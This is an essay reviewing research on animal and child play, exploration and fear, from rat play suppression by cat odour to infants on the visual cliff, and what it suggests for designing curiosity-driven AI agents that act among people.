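# What Research on Animal and Child Play Implies for Curiosity-Driven AI Agents in Shared Environments

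## What are play, exploration and curiosity?

Play is behaviour that animals and children repeat for its own sake, mostly when nothing urgent threatens them. Exploration is the gathering of information about something unfamiliar. Engineers have drawn on both to build curiosity-driven agents, which are AI systems that choose their own actions and either earn reward for finding what is new or learnable or have a built-in disposition to look for it. Once such an agent works among people, a practical question is what limits its experiments. Young animals and children face a version of the same problem, since trying things out can hurt them and others, and biologists and psychologists have decades of observations on how they manage. Those observations can only suggest what to test in machines, and experiments on machines are needed to find out whether any of it carries over.

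In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a coding assistant control of a body on a small simulated island. A file in its workspace described it as curious, easily bored and interested in learning, and nobody assigned it a task. Thirteen copies ran for thirty hours each. They stacked cubes, climbed hills, drew figures on the ground and tested the island's physics. In its fifth hour, one copy experimented with throwing the island's only ring, first gently and then hard, and the ring went over the edge into the ocean. The loss had no lasting consequences, because no one else was on the island and the simulator put every object back at the end of the hour.

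The same throw would happen in a shared environment if there were no reset and other people were present. A shared environment is a physical or digital setting, such as a kitchen or a company's codebase, in which an agent's actions can affect people, animals or other agents. A bystander is someone who is affected by an agent's or animal's exploration but has not agreed to take part. Two dogs wrestling in a garden are partners, and either can walk away, but the person who planted the flower bed is a bystander. Cloos and colleagues write of their own agents that a road or a factory "is no place to improvise".

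### How biologists recognise play

People find play easy to spot in dogs and monkeys, largely because those animals resemble people. *Play Behavior* describes young cockroaches that compete using the movements of serious fighting but without its usual outcomes. Researchers have declined to call this play, though nearly everyone would call the same behavior play in two puppies. The island agents also resemble people, because they write fluent English about what they are doing, so readers may be too quick to call their behavior play. One agent announced that it wanted to do "something more personal" before it spelled out its name in cubes.

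To reduce the pull of the observer's sympathies, Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, sets five criteria. A behaviour counts as play only if it meets all five, each in at least one respect:

1. It is not fully functional in the form or setting in which it appears. Some part of it does nothing for the animal's survival at that moment.
2. It is spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding or done for its own sake.
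3. It differs from the serious version in form or timing. It may be incomplete, exaggerated, awkward, unusually early in life, or aimed at a different target.
4. The animal repeats it, in a similar but not rigidly fixed form, during at least part of its development.
5. It starts when the animal has enough food, is healthy, is free from acute or chronic stress, and has no strong competing drive such as foraging, mating or avoiding predators.

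Some octopuses handle a test tube cap in a way that meets the criteria for play. *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides* (Jarmoluk and Pelled, 2025) describes nine captive animals, three of which learned to unscrew the cap to reach the shrimp inside. After eating, all three turned to the cap. The octopus let it float up into the current, pulled it back and released it again, more than five times in a row. The cap is not food, and nobody had trained or rewarded the octopuses to release it. The behavior also differs from a real capture, in which the octopus eats its prey at once. Eight episodes in three animals are limited evidence about octopuses in general, but they show how the criteria work.

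A caged mink that paces up and down fails, although pacing is also repetitive and also gets the animal nothing. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* lists pacing among the stereotypic behaviours, separately from play, and ties it to restricted movement and too little stimulation, so the fifth criterion is in doubt from the start. The fourth rules it out more plainly. Play repeats with abundant variation, as *The Neurobiology of Behavior and Its Applicability for Animal Welfare* puts the contrast, and stereotyped behaviour is inflexible. (An artificial agent stuck in a loop would fail for the same reason.)

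The three usual kinds of animal play are social play (chasing and wrestling with others), object play (carrying, shaking, dropping or biting things) and locomotor play (running, leaping and twisting with no destination). They mix easily, as in Burghardt's example of two dogs that chase a stick, both grab it and end up in a tug-of-war. But they probably don't share a single underlying basis. Pellis and Pellis report that a lineage can evolve one kind without the others, that the kinds rise and fall at different ages, and that an individual that does more of one is no more likely to do more of another. A finding about play fighting in rats therefore may not hold for object play in octopuses. This makes the biology harder to apply to the island agents, because each was alone in its world with only objects to play with, while play fighting is among the most intensely studied forms of play, as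 *Play fighting revisited* (2024) notes.

Two of the five criteria are hard to apply in practice. Adults of some species benefit immediately from play, which blurs the first. The problem with the fifth matters more here. It requires what ethologists, who study animal behaviour, call a relaxed field, meaning a situation free of urgent threats and needs. Severe stress does seem to dampen play, but Pellis and Pellis point out that mild to moderate stress may increase it, and that in some situations play itself reduces stress. How much stress is too much depends on the species and the behaviour. Burghardt's own wording allows for this, since he accepts that boredom and social deprivation may encourage play. Shorter versions tend to omit the exception. Jarmoluk and Pelled, for example, require the animal to be free of stress and competition. St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues (2025), in *From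 welfare indicator to welfare contributor*, are more careful and write that animals play "most commonly" in a relaxed setting. A rule that let an agent explore only at zero risk would thus be stricter than the conditions in which animals play.

If the definition of play includes a relaxed setting, then the claim that animals play when they are safe is partly true by definition and can't count as a discovery. Researchers can avoid this problem by using only the first four criteria to identify the behaviour, then measuring how much of it occurs under threat or hunger. These are the experiments worth adapting for machines.

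The fifth criterion, a relaxed state, is even odder when applied to an artificial agent. Cloos and colleagues compare their agents with theories of play on four signatures: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and activity pursued for its own sake. They do not include a relaxed state, and it is hard to see how they could. Their agents did not get hungry, and one that stepped off the edge of the island reappeared at its starting point. Such an agent is always in a relaxed field as far as its own survival goes. Any danger that should restrain it is a danger to others, and an animal's fear of hawks is at best a loose model for that kind of restraint.

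### Exploration comes before play

People often use "play" and "exploration" interchangeably, and so did many scientists until the psychologist Corinne Hutt distinguished them in a 1966 paper, reprinted in *Play* (Bruner, Jolly and Sylva, 1976). She studied thirty nursery-school children aged three to five in a small room they knew fairly well. The children first had two sessions with five toys to get used to the set-up. They then had six ten-minute sessions, normally forty-eight hours apart, with the same toys and an unfamiliar object, a red metal box on four brass legs with a lever that ended in a blue wooden ball.

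Four counters recorded the lever's movements, one for each direction. Hutt could uncover the counters so the child saw them turn, and could switch on a bell for one direction and a buzzer for another. This gave her four conditions: no sound and no visible counters, counters only, sound only, and both. An observer sat in the corner, supposedly finishing some work, and made an entry every ten seconds.

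When the box was silent, the children examined it less each session, along a roughly exponential curve. When it made noise, they handled it more and more until the fifth session. But Hutt found that the time they spent investigating it, with eyes and hands both on the box, fell steadily in the noisy conditions too, while other activities increased. Children leaned on the lever to keep the bell ringing while they looked round the room, ran about with a toy truck and rang the bell each time they passed, or used the box as a seat or a bridge. Their faces, intent at first, had relaxed.

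Hutt described the change as a move from "what does this object do?" to "what can I do with this object?". Children began to play with the box only when they seemed to know it, and a child who came across a new property during a game went back to investigating. Play could also get in the way of learning, as it did for one boy who started his game early and never found the buzzer.

*Exploring a Novel Object by Preschool Children* reports two later studies with Hutt's box, each a single encounter of ten or fifteen minutes, and in both the children again explored first and played afterwards. *Back to Actual Behavior* criticises the method because the box's properties fixed which actions could count, and because observers who watched the box probably missed much of what else the children did. A box with a bell and a buzzer also soon leaves a child little to discover, unlike most places outside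 a laboratory. Hutt thought exploration and play were hard to tell apart in infants, for whom nearly everything is new, and St John Wallis and colleagues mention a recent theory that play evolved as a by-product of exploration. The difference is therefore probably one of degree, but the distinction remains useful, and St John Wallis and colleagues still use Hutt's two questions nearly sixty years later.

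### Reward for novelty

Rewards can be extrinsic, coming from outside an activity, or intrinsic to it. In one experiment, according to Queen Mary University of London, bumble bees learned to roll a ball to a target for sugary food, an extrinsic reward. The researchers noticed that bees also rolled balls outside the experiment, when no food was on offer, and a follow-up study confirmed that they did so repeatedly and without training. Whatever reward kept these bees rolling was intrinsic. Burghardt, who took no part in the follow-up study, told National Geographic that it was one of the "best experiments" on animal play.

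In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, both kinds are numbers. The task or its designer supplies the extrinsic reward. The agent computes the intrinsic reward for itself, from novelty, surprise, learning or control. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form, which in simplified notation is:

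r = r_ext + η × r_int

Here r is the total reward the agent receives at a given moment for taking an action in a state, meaning the situation it is in. The extrinsic reward for that state and action is r_ext, and the intrinsic reward is r_int. The scaling factor η (eta) sets how heavily the intrinsic reward counts, and a designer can let it shrink as training goes on. The agent learns to maximize the sum of r over time, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

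Suppose r_int is one divided by the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, and η is 0.5. The bonus, η × r_int, is then 0.5 for the first try, 0.25 for the second and about 0.17 for the third. If a useful step on the task gives a reward of 0.2, an agent that looks only one step ahead will choose the useless new action twice and then switch to the useful step.

That falling bonus looks much like the children's falling interest in the silent box. But when Hutt's children had finished investigating the noisy box, they began to play with it. When the bonus runs out, nothing in the formula makes the agent do anything further with the object, and it moves on to the next unfamiliar thing. Most artificial curiosity works this way. *PlayPolicy* (2026) summarizes intrinsic-motivation methods as rewarding an agent for reaching novel or hard-to-predict states. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*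 (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces a later refinement that rewards improvement in the agent's predictions instead of surprise itself, but the agent is still learning what the object does. The clearest exception among the methods that Caron and colleagues list is empowerment, which rewards an agent for having control over what happens next and so comes closer to Hutt's second question.

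Artificial curiosity mostly resembles exploration, so results about play transfer to it less directly than the word "playful" suggests. Animals and children play with what they know, whereas a reward for novelty sends an agent towards whatever it knows least, where it is also least able to foresee damage. *PlayPolicy* argues more narrowly that, for robot hands, such signals drive broad exploration but do not steer the robot towards safe contact with objects.

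Agents built on language models fit this picture less well, because their curiosity may come from an instruction and involve no bonus. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current ones should not be called "curious", because they vary what they sample from a fixed model and do not update any model of their surroundings. The island agents are a partial counterexample, since they used written notes to carry techniques from one hour to the next. Their habit of finding new games for the same ring and cubes also resembles Hutt's play more than a novelty bonus does. The label hardly matters to a bystander, because an agent disposed to try things out will act on the world whether or not it is called curious.

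In the formula, only a small η and a fading intrinsic reward limit the agent's experiments. Caron and colleagues warn that a bonus for prediction error may never fade in a noisy environment, and that a persistent bonus can pull the agent away from the best way of doing its task. They also show that the formula can be read as maximising task reward subject to a minimum amount of exploration. This constraint sets no upper limit on exploration. Neither reward term includes effects on bystanders unless the designer adds them. If a household robot knocks someone's cup off a table while sweeping, r_ext doesn't change unless the designer thought of cups, and r_int may rise because the crash was new.

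## When do animals play, and what makes them stop?

Most of the experimental evidence on what stops play comes from young laboratory rats. They play often and in pairs, and their play consists of movements that an observer can count. *Play and Adversity* (Siviy, 2010) reviews about twenty-five years of these experiments, many of them Siviy's own. His laboratory counts nape contacts, in which one rat touches the back of another's neck with its snout or front paws, and pins, in which one rat lies on its back with the other on top. Rats begin to play at about fifteen days old, soon after they can walk. They play most at four to five weeks and less as they approach puberty.

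An observer can count pins without judging whether the rats are relaxed, which avoids the circular definition. The experimenter can then withhold food, switch on a light or add the smell of a cat, and see whether the count changes.

### Hunger and bright light

Rats that have gone twenty-four hours without food hardly play. In an experiment by Siviy and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, hungry rats got a single twenty-minute chance to eat and immediately played as much as they had before the fast.

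Twenty minutes of eating probably doesn't make up for a day of missed food, so the rats apparently start playing again before they have rebuilt their reserves. Sharpe (2011), in *So you think you know why animals play*, puts play at 2 to 3 percent of a rat's daily energy budget, so a hungry rat saves little energy by giving it up. Taken together, I think these facts suggest that rats stop playing in response to the feeling of hunger, or some bodily signal that goes with it, more than to the amount of stored energy. The feeding experiment can't cleanly separate these explanations.

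Bright light suppresses play even faster. Rats are mostly active at night, so Siviy's laboratory watches them in a chamber lit by dim red bulbs. In one five-minute test, the experimenters switched on a bright light after 100 seconds, and play dropped at once. They switched it off after another 100 seconds, and the rats went back to playing almost immediately. Siviy concludes that rats stop playing when they are uncomfortable or when something sharply disrupts their routine, and that they resume quickly once conditions improve.

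### The smell of a cat

Fear of cats lasts much longer. Rats as young as eighteen days old react defensively to the smell of a cat without any training, so researchers can frighten them without causing pain. When Panksepp placed a small tuft of cat fur in a chamber where rats normally played, they stopped playing that day. His team cleaned the chamber thoroughly, but the rats did not play there for another three to five days. In a separate study, Panksepp and a colleague cut the nerve that carries pheromone signals from the nose to the brain, and cat odour no longer suppressed play. The rats were therefore reacting to the smell and not just to a strange object.

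Siviy repeated the experiment, exposing some rats to pieces of a fabric collar that a cat had worn and others to pieces of an unworn collar. Rats stopped playing near the worn collar and did not play for up to seven days after the exposure. This puzzled Siviy and his colleagues, because their hungry rats had started playing again as soon as they ate. They suspected that the effect lasted because a frightened rat had nowhere to hide in the bare plastic chamber. They tested another group with a small hide box in one corner, but the results were almost identical, with no play near the collar or for the next seven days.

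Where the rats smelled the collar did affect how long their play was suppressed. In *Effects of chlordiazepoxide on predator odor-induced reductions of playfulness in juvenile rats*, Siviy, Steets and DeBrouse (2010) found that rats that had smelled it in the play chamber still played less there twenty-four hours later. When rats smelled it in one place and played in another, the suppression lasted for up to three hours.

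The simplest explanation is that the smell causes alarm that fades within hours wherever the rat goes, and also teaches the rat that a particular place is dangerous. This learning, called contextual fear conditioning, can outlast the alarm by days.

Siviy describes an experiment on early handling that fits this explanation well. He and Kelly Harrison briefly separated some rat pups from their mothers each day during the pups' first two weeks. This tends to make rats less fearful later, apparently because the mother licks and grooms the pups more when they return. As juveniles, the handled rats stopped playing near cat odour as completely as the others. But when they returned to the same chamber the next day, they played normally, while the unhandled rats still held back. Handling had weakened the lasting fear of the place but not the immediate reaction to the odour.

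Siviy, Steets and DeBrouse also gave some rats chlordiazepoxide, an anti-anxiety drug sold as Librium. It did not restore play near the cat-scented collar, or in the same chamber a day later. It helped only when the rats had smelled the collar in their home cage and then played elsewhere, and even then it increased nape contacts but not pins.

The seven-day figure may still partly reflect laboratory conditions. *Wild Norway Rats Do Not Avoid Predator Scents When Collecting Food* reports on a colony of barn rats that collected food in a familiar place, with walls to run along and burrows close by. None of nine predator odours kept them away or slowed them down. Other field studies also tend to find weaker effects of predator odour than laboratory studies do. A rat might well take risks for food that it wouldn't take to play. But the result makes it unlikely that predator odour automatically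 stops everything a rat does, regardless of where the rat is and what it knows about the place.

### Safety in numbers

The experiments so far used rats in pairs, so they don't show whether rats in a larger group would feel safe enough to keep playing. The chance that a predator catches any particular animal falls as the group grows, and rats seem to behave accordingly. Four cage-mates exposed to cat fur huddle together, but two do not.

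Bowen, Kevin and colleagues (2013), in *Defensive Aggregation (Huddling) in Rattus Norvegicus toward Predator Odor*, put rats into an arena 1.2 metres square for fifty minutes, either alone or in groups of four. In half the tests, the arena also held a two-gram ball of cat fur, warmed to roughly the body temperature of a live cat. Groups without the fur played and groomed one another. In groups with the fur, both activities stopped completely, and the rats huddled instead.

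Rats that faced the fur in groups spent less time motionless, groomed themselves more and approached the fur more often than rats that faced it alone. So company reduced their fear, but not enough to bring back play. The experiment compared only two groups of four rats with fur against two groups of four without, and the rats were twelve-week-old males, well past the age at which rats play most. It is a useful check on the work with juvenile pairs, but I wouldn't rely much on it alone.

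In another experiment, Bowen and colleagues found large differences between rats. Thirty-two rats, in groups of four, encountered cat fur every day for a week. Some approached it five or more times in a twenty-minute session, others twice or less, and most of these rats were consistent from day to day. Three days after the last session, each rat went back into the arena alone, with a hide box but no fur. The rats that had approached the fur now behaved like rats that had never smelled it, while those that had kept away hid for longer. The rats that kept away had also been more timid in a test before the experiment, so approaching the fur may not be what reduced the other rats' fear. Nobody measured play in the final test, but the results suggest that some rats would have been ready to play much sooner than a figure such as "up to seven days" implies.

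### Keeping a lookout

When Siviy's group added the hide box, about 75 percent of the pinning took place inside it, and later studies confirmed the figure. The group had expected the rats to go on playing in the main chamber, which had more room for chasing. Siviy suggests that rats may lower their risk from predators by choosing where they play. Two rats in a small box may also simply end up on top of each other more often.

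The researchers also used the box to measure caution. A wary rat stays inside and pushes its snout out of the entrance to scan the chamber, so they timed how long at least one rat of the pair was doing this. Rats that had met the cat collar somewhere else soon played at their normal level again but kept scanning a good deal, as did the handled rats. Playfulness and caution can therefore coexist, and a rat that is playing normally may still be wary.

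The measure was recorded for each pair, not each rat, so it doesn't show that a rat wrestles and keeps watch at the same instant. One rat may look out while the other waits, or both may stop for a moment. Chlordiazepoxide seems to have made this division of labour more common. Near the collar, treated pairs were less likely to be in the box together and more likely to have one rat in the box and the other in the chamber.

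The rats keep checking for danger after they resume, and they stay away longest from the place where the trouble occurred. These results suggest trying both behaviors in a curiosity-driven agent, since a rule that checks for danger only once, before exploration begins, would copy only part of what the rats do.

### What happens in the brain

Rats still play after surgeons remove almost all of their neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, so the basic circuitry for play must lie deeper. One candidate is the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that helps control calls, attack and escape. Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023) examined this region in young rats that played with a human hand (*Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat periaqueductal gray*). The rats chased the hand, let the experimenter tickle them and gave the high-pitched calls that rats make when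 they are enjoying themselves.

The researchers first injected the region with muscimol, a drug that quiets nerve cells. The four treated rats chased the hand less and called less when tickled, although they could still make the calls. The researchers then recorded from 85 cells in five rats. Of the 82 cells they could test during the chasing game, 41 fired more and 10 fired less. The region consists of several columns that run from front to back. The cells that responded strongly to both play and tickling were mostly in the lateral (side) column, and none were in the columns nearer the top, which earlier work had linked to fear and escape.

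The researchers then tested the effect of mood by tickling rats on a raised platform under strong light, which makes rats anxious. The rats called much less, and the cells that had responded strongly to play and tickling responded less to tickling. Across fifteen such cells from three rats, the median firing rate fell from 11.1 to 9.2 spikes a second. Finally, the team used light to silence the lateral columns of three rats for ten seconds at a time while they played with other rats. During those seconds, the three rats played less than control rats.

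Bowen and colleagues found more of a protein that marks recently active cells in several columns of the same region after rats had smelled cat fur. Neither they nor Gloveli and colleagues showed that the columns for defence shut down the column for play, though one could imagine such a switch from the two results together. Gloveli and colleagues frightened their rats with height and light, not with a predator, and under those conditions they measured the response to tickling, not to play. The drop in firing may also be a result of the rats losing their playful mood rather than its cause. The silencing experiment shows that rats need the lateral column in order to play, but not that danger stops play by acting on it.

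The silencing result is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. It rests on three rats, and the overall test for a difference between the groups over time missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.089), although the comparison for the seconds of silencing itself passed. Gloveli and colleagues say they don't yet know how these circuits produce play. Their work gives a plausible location for the mechanism that stops play quickly, but it doesn't address the slower suppression, the days of avoidance after a cat has been in the room.

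### Hungry calves

Hunger reduces play in other mammals too. Siviy cites an experiment in which squirrel monkeys played drastically less when food became harder to get, and a study of 111 Kenyan schoolchildren in which those with better diets were more active on the playground. The Kenyan study found only a correlation, so the better-fed children may have been more active for other reasons. Researchers have learned more about mild hunger from calves, because dairy farms routinely give them about 6 litres of milk a day when they would drink 10 to 13 if they could.

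In several experiments, calves on the smaller ration ran and leaped less in their home pens than calves on the larger one. In one of these experiments, the difference disappeared when the researchers put the well-fed calves back on the standard ration. But in another experiment, calves on three quarters of the standard ration ran and jumped more than calves on all of it.

*Milk allowance affects play responsiveness in calves* (St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues, 2026) looked at more than how much calves ran. The researchers kept twenty-two calves in pairs and gave one calf in each pair 6 litres of milk a day and the other up to 12. Calves allowed 12 litres drank 9.5 on average. After a week, each pair spent fifteen minutes in a straw-covered arena of about 31 square metres, and the next day each calf went in alone.

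The two groups ran, kicked and bucked about equally, with or without company. But when its companion started to run, a calf on 6 litres was about 20 percentage points less likely to join in than a calf in the other group. The researchers tested seven outcomes, so one could differ by chance, but this difference (p = 0.005) would remain significant after a strict correction for seven tests.

St John Wallis and colleagues suggest that hunger raises the threshold for joining a game. A roomy new arena still set hungry calves running, but the sight of another calf running often did not. Because every pair had one hungry and one well-fed calf, the design can't rule out that the hungry calves may have joined in less because of something in how well-fed calves start to run. In an earlier study, well-fed calves played less when they lived with underfed calves than when all their companions were well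 fed, which supports the idea that hunger affects companions' play as well as the hungry animal's own.

Rats almost stop playing after a day without food, while a meagre diet has smaller and less consistent effects on play in calves. Counting only running in the 2026 experiment would have missed the effect of hunger.

### When hardship increases play

The hungry calves ran as much as the others, and St John Wallis and colleagues think the housing may have hidden the effect of hunger. The calves lived in small hutches, where the gap between the indoor and outdoor halves was too narrow to run through. Both groups may have been so eager to run by the time they reached the arena that the difference in milk hardly mattered. This is an explanation after the fact, but other researchers had already found that calves from cramped pens run more when they get the space.

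The same rebound occurs with social play. Panksepp and Beatty (1980), in *Social deprivation and play in rats*, found that young rats pinned each other far more after a period without company, and less after plenty of it. The effect is large enough for laboratories to rely on, and Panksepp, Siviy and Normansell, in *The psychobiology of play*, recommend isolation to bring play under tight experimental control. Ikemoto and Panksepp, in *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*, separated some pups from their mother and littermates at fifteen days old. More than a week later, pairs of these rats wrestled as much as rats raised in a family, and made more nape contacts.

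Isolation is hardly good for a young rat, so a lot of play doesn't prove that an animal has been living well. Nor does it show that rats play in danger, because the burst of play came after the isolation had ended and a partner was available. Siviy (2008), in *Effects of Pre-pubertal Social Experiences on the Responsiveness of Juvenile Rats*, tested the effects of isolation and threat together by exposing both isolated and socially housed rats to cat odour. The odour reduced play by a similar amount in both groups, so any extra eagerness to play in the isolated rats didn't protect against its effect.

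The claim that animals play only when they are safe is harder to defend when they play under continuing stress. Held and Špinka (2011), in *Animal play and animal welfare*, accept that play often disappears when an animal's survival or health is threatened, but add that it can also increase in stressful situations and when parents give less care. Pellis and Pellis also think that mild or moderate stress may increase play. But individual cases can have more than one explanation. Galápagos fur seal pups that spend more time apart from their mothers, for instance, also spend more time play-fighting. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi, in *Playing on the Edge of the Sea*, connect this with the mothers' habit of keeping their pups close and away from others. A pup whose mother has gone to sea may be under more stress, but it is also freer to play with other pups.

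Stress can change the kind of play as well as the amount. Siviy describes a study in which children being treated for leukaemia played less overall than healthy children of the same age. As their anxiety rose, they turned from group play to playing alone, and their play became more repetitive. Most of these changes would not show up in a count of minutes spent playing. Play that keeps losing variety also starts to look less like play by the biologists' criteria.

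Animals also play when they have no energy to spare. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi cite a study of young Assamese macaques in which those that did more running and leaping grew more slowly. The males played more than the females, and their growth slowed more. If the monkeys had strictly put their needs before play, they would presumably have grown first.

### The fur seal pups

The strongest evidence that animals can be in danger while they play comes from the biologist Robert Harcourt, who watched sea lions hunt young fur seals on the coast of South America. According to Llamazares-Martín and Palagi, he recorded 102 attacks, of which 26 ended in a kill, and in 85 percent of the kills the pups had been playing in tidal pools. Sharpe gives the same two figures for the kills and adds that the pups spent only 6 percent of their time playing.

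About 22 of the 26 pups, or 85 percent, were killed during play. If play had nothing to do with the risk, one would expect 6 percent of the kills, or between one and two, to happen during play. Taken at face value, the figures mean that a minute of play was more than eighty times as dangerous as a minute of anything else.

That ratio almost certainly overstates the effect of play. The pups were playing in pools at the edge of the sea, where sea lions can reach them, and the other 94 percent of their time presumably included many hours of rest on land. Isolating the effect of play would require comparing playing pups with non-playing pups in the same pools. The 85 percent also refers to kills, not all attacks, so we can't tell from it whether sea lions attacked playing pups more often or just caught them more easily. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi favour an explanation that would cover both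 possibilities, which is that a playing animal attends to its playmate instead of its surroundings and may also be easier for a predator to find.

Location also matters, because pups can't always choose a place that is both safe and good for play. *Risk exposure trade-offs in the ontogeny of sexual segregation* describes this conflict among Antarctic fur seals on Bird Island. Mothers lead their pups up from the beach to the safer tussock grass. The beach and the water offer the best chances to meet other pups and play, but on the beach fighting males trample pups, females bite pups that aren't their own, and giant petrels attack them. Even so, male pups in particular spend more of their time there. Laboratory rats could wrestle under cover in a hide box, but seal pups seem to have no comparable shelter where they can play together.

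The findings on fur seals and rats are consistent, because both animals can respond only to danger they notice. A rat stops playing when it smells a cat. A pup in a pool may have had no sign of the sea lion until the attack, or may have missed the sign because it was busy playing. Sharpe's and Harcourt's figures can't show which happened. Better senses would help in the first case, and keeping a better lookout would help in the second.

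The claim that animals play only when safe is therefore roughly right for severe danger that the player can perceive, and the best evidence comes from rats exposed to cat odour. The claim is too strong for mild hunger and moderate stress, where play may decrease, change form or even increase. It is wrong about how safe playing animals actually are, as the fur seals show. A rule copied from the rats would protect an artificial agent only to the extent that the agent could detect danger in time.

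## How do children learn where it is safe to explore?

A young rat avoids the smell of a cat without any training. A one-year-old at the top of a staircase has less to guide them, but an adult who knows about stairs is usually nearby. An infant who is unsure will often look at the adult and act on the adult's reaction. Psychologists call this social referencing.

### The visual cliff

The best-known test of social referencing uses the visual cliff, a table with a strong transparent top. A checkerboard pattern lies directly under the surface on one side and some way below it on the other. A baby crawling across sees an edge but can't fall. Sorce, Emde and colleagues (1985), in *Maternal Emotional Signaling*, set the apparent drop at 30 centimetres, because infants in pilot tests had stopped at that height and looked at their mothers. Each twelve-month-old crawled towards the edge while the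 mother stood silently on the far side, holding a single facial expression. The infant had two minutes to cross.

When infants faced an apparent drop, 74 percent crossed if their mother looked joyful and 73 percent if she looked interested. Only 11 percent crossed if she looked angry, and none if she looked fearful. *When Infants Take Mothers' Advice* (Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues, 2008) reports these figures and also describes a version with no apparent drop, in which most infants never looked at their mothers. *Visual Cliff Experiment*, from the University of Washington institute I-LABS, says nearly 75 percent never looked, and that the infants who did look and saw a fearful face crossed anyway.

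The fear result is less clear than "none" suggests. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, point out that 11 of the 17 infants in the fear group went over the edge and then retreated. On a real drop they would already have fallen. About 40 percent of the infants dropped out of the study, possibly because a mother's frozen face is itself upsetting. Later attempts to repeat the experiment also gave different results. In one, with a drop of about 26 centimetres, 63 percent of infants stayed put even though their mothers looked happy. In another, infants with encouraging mothers took an average of 215 seconds to cross, longer than Sorce's whole trial.

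Infants do seem to learn what to avoid from a parent's fear, though the effect is moderate. *Parent to Offspring Fear Transmission via Modeling in Early Life* (Nimphy, Venetikidi and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments and observations in which a parent reacted to an unfamiliar toy, stranger or situation. Infants avoided the new thing more when the parent had seemed afraid, by a little under half a standard deviation (g = 0.46), but only 11 of the 21 studies that measured avoidance separately found the effect. Infants can also learn from strangers' reactions. *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve‐Month‐Olds' Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration* cites an experiment in which infants watched videos of actors reacting to objects. Twelve-month-olds later avoided an object that had drawn a negative reaction, but ten-month-olds did not.

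### When infants ignore advice

Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues wanted to test how infants weigh advice against what they see for themselves, which a single 30-centimetre drop can't show. They built a carpeted walkway with an adjustable slope and no glass, and an experimenter stayed alongside to catch anyone who fell. They first spent about thirty trials finding the steepest slope that each of twenty-four eighteen-month-olds could usually walk down. This limit ranged from 12 to 40 degrees, so a slope that one infant could walk down easily was impossible for another.

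Each mother then encouraged her infant to walk down on some trials and discouraged it on others, using whatever words, faces and gestures came naturally. On slopes at the limit of their ability, infants tried to walk on 74 percent of trials when encouraged and 27 percent when discouraged. On slopes that were clearly safe or clearly too steep, the mother's advice made no reliable difference.

The researchers had told the mothers to ignore the steepness, so they often urged infants down slopes the infants couldn't manage and warned them off slopes they could. None of the twenty-four infants always obeyed, and one who did would have fallen often. In another experiment, eighteen-month-olds wearing slippery Teflon-soled shoes began to follow their mothers' advice on shallow slopes as well. They seem to have noticed that their own judgement had become less reliable.

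Infants who have just learned to walk often attempt drops that are too big for them, even when their mothers discourage them. Karasik and colleagues tested three groups of infants on a real drop, adjustable from 0 to 90 centimetres. Twelve-month-olds with about four months of crawling experience never tried to crawl over a drop 6 centimetres beyond their limit when their mothers discouraged them. Twelve-month-olds who had been walking for about six weeks tried to walk over such a drop on 64 percent of trials when discouraged and 55 percent when encouraged. Experienced eighteen-month-old walkers behaved much like the crawlers.

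There were only ten new walkers, and each had one or two trials at each height, so the difference between 55 and 64 percent means little. But the warnings clearly didn't stop them. Infants in all three groups did notice the warnings, since they hesitated almost twice as long when their mothers discouraged them. At 90 centimetres, warnings cut the new walkers' attempts from 45 to 30 percent, so the experimenter still often had to catch them. Advice therefore helped least reliably where infants most needed it. Karasik and colleagues suggest that the new walkers failed to realise they didn't know what to do.

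### The secure base

These experiments show more about how infants respond to warnings than to permission. Without a neutral face for comparison, nobody can tell whether a happy face makes infants bolder or just doesn't deter them the way a frightened one does. Only two of the twenty-three studies that Nimphy and colleagues reviewed included a neutral face. Comparing children who have a caregiver nearby with children who don't comes closer to answering the question.

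The psychologist Mary Ainsworth described the caregiver as a secure base from which an infant explores and to which it returns when alarmed or hurt. She had watched infants do this at home, first in Uganda and later in Baltimore. To observe it under more controlled conditions, she and her colleagues devised the Strange Situation, a series of episodes of about three minutes each in an unfamiliar room with toys. The mother and infant begin alone. A stranger joins them, and then the mother leaves and returns twice.

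In a 1970 study by Ainsworth and Silvia Bell, fifty-six one-year-olds explored most while alone with their mothers. They explored less once a stranger came in, and exploration stayed low when the mother left. It partly recovered when she returned and fell again when she left a second time. Every infant went through the episodes in the same order, but tiredness alone would have produced a steady decline, without the recovery.

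A mother's presence seems to encourage infants to explore in general, though it gives them no information about any particular toy. It works as a safety cue, meaning anything a player perceives that indicates low danger. When an infant reaches the edge of a drop, the mother's facial expression gives more specific information about whether that drop is safe. Infants appear to use both cues, but separation is also distressing in itself, and a crying infant is less likely to examine toys.

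### What children investigate

A child who feels safe still has to choose which toy to pick up. Novelty, which Corinne Hutt studied with her red box, can explain only part of that choice. In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) showed sixty-four preschoolers a box with two levers. In one condition, the child and the experimenter always pressed their levers at the same moment, and a duck and a straw puppet popped up together, so either lever might have worked either toy, or both. In three other conditions, the children also saw each lever pressed separately, which showed them which lever worked which toy.

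The experimenter then put the familiar box beside a new one and left for a minute. Children who had seen each lever work alone mostly reached for the new box first. Those who had seen the confounded evidence spent more of the minute on the familiar one. Twelve of these sixteen children pressed each lever separately at some point, which was the experiment needed to find out what each lever did. They may not have planned it, because they also often pressed both levers together.

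If the children's only reward had been a bonus based on how rarely they had tried something, they would have chosen the new box. Their behaviour fits better with a reward for resolving uncertainty. However, most of the children were visitors to a science museum, and Schulz and Bonawitz didn't test whether the children had learned which lever did what.

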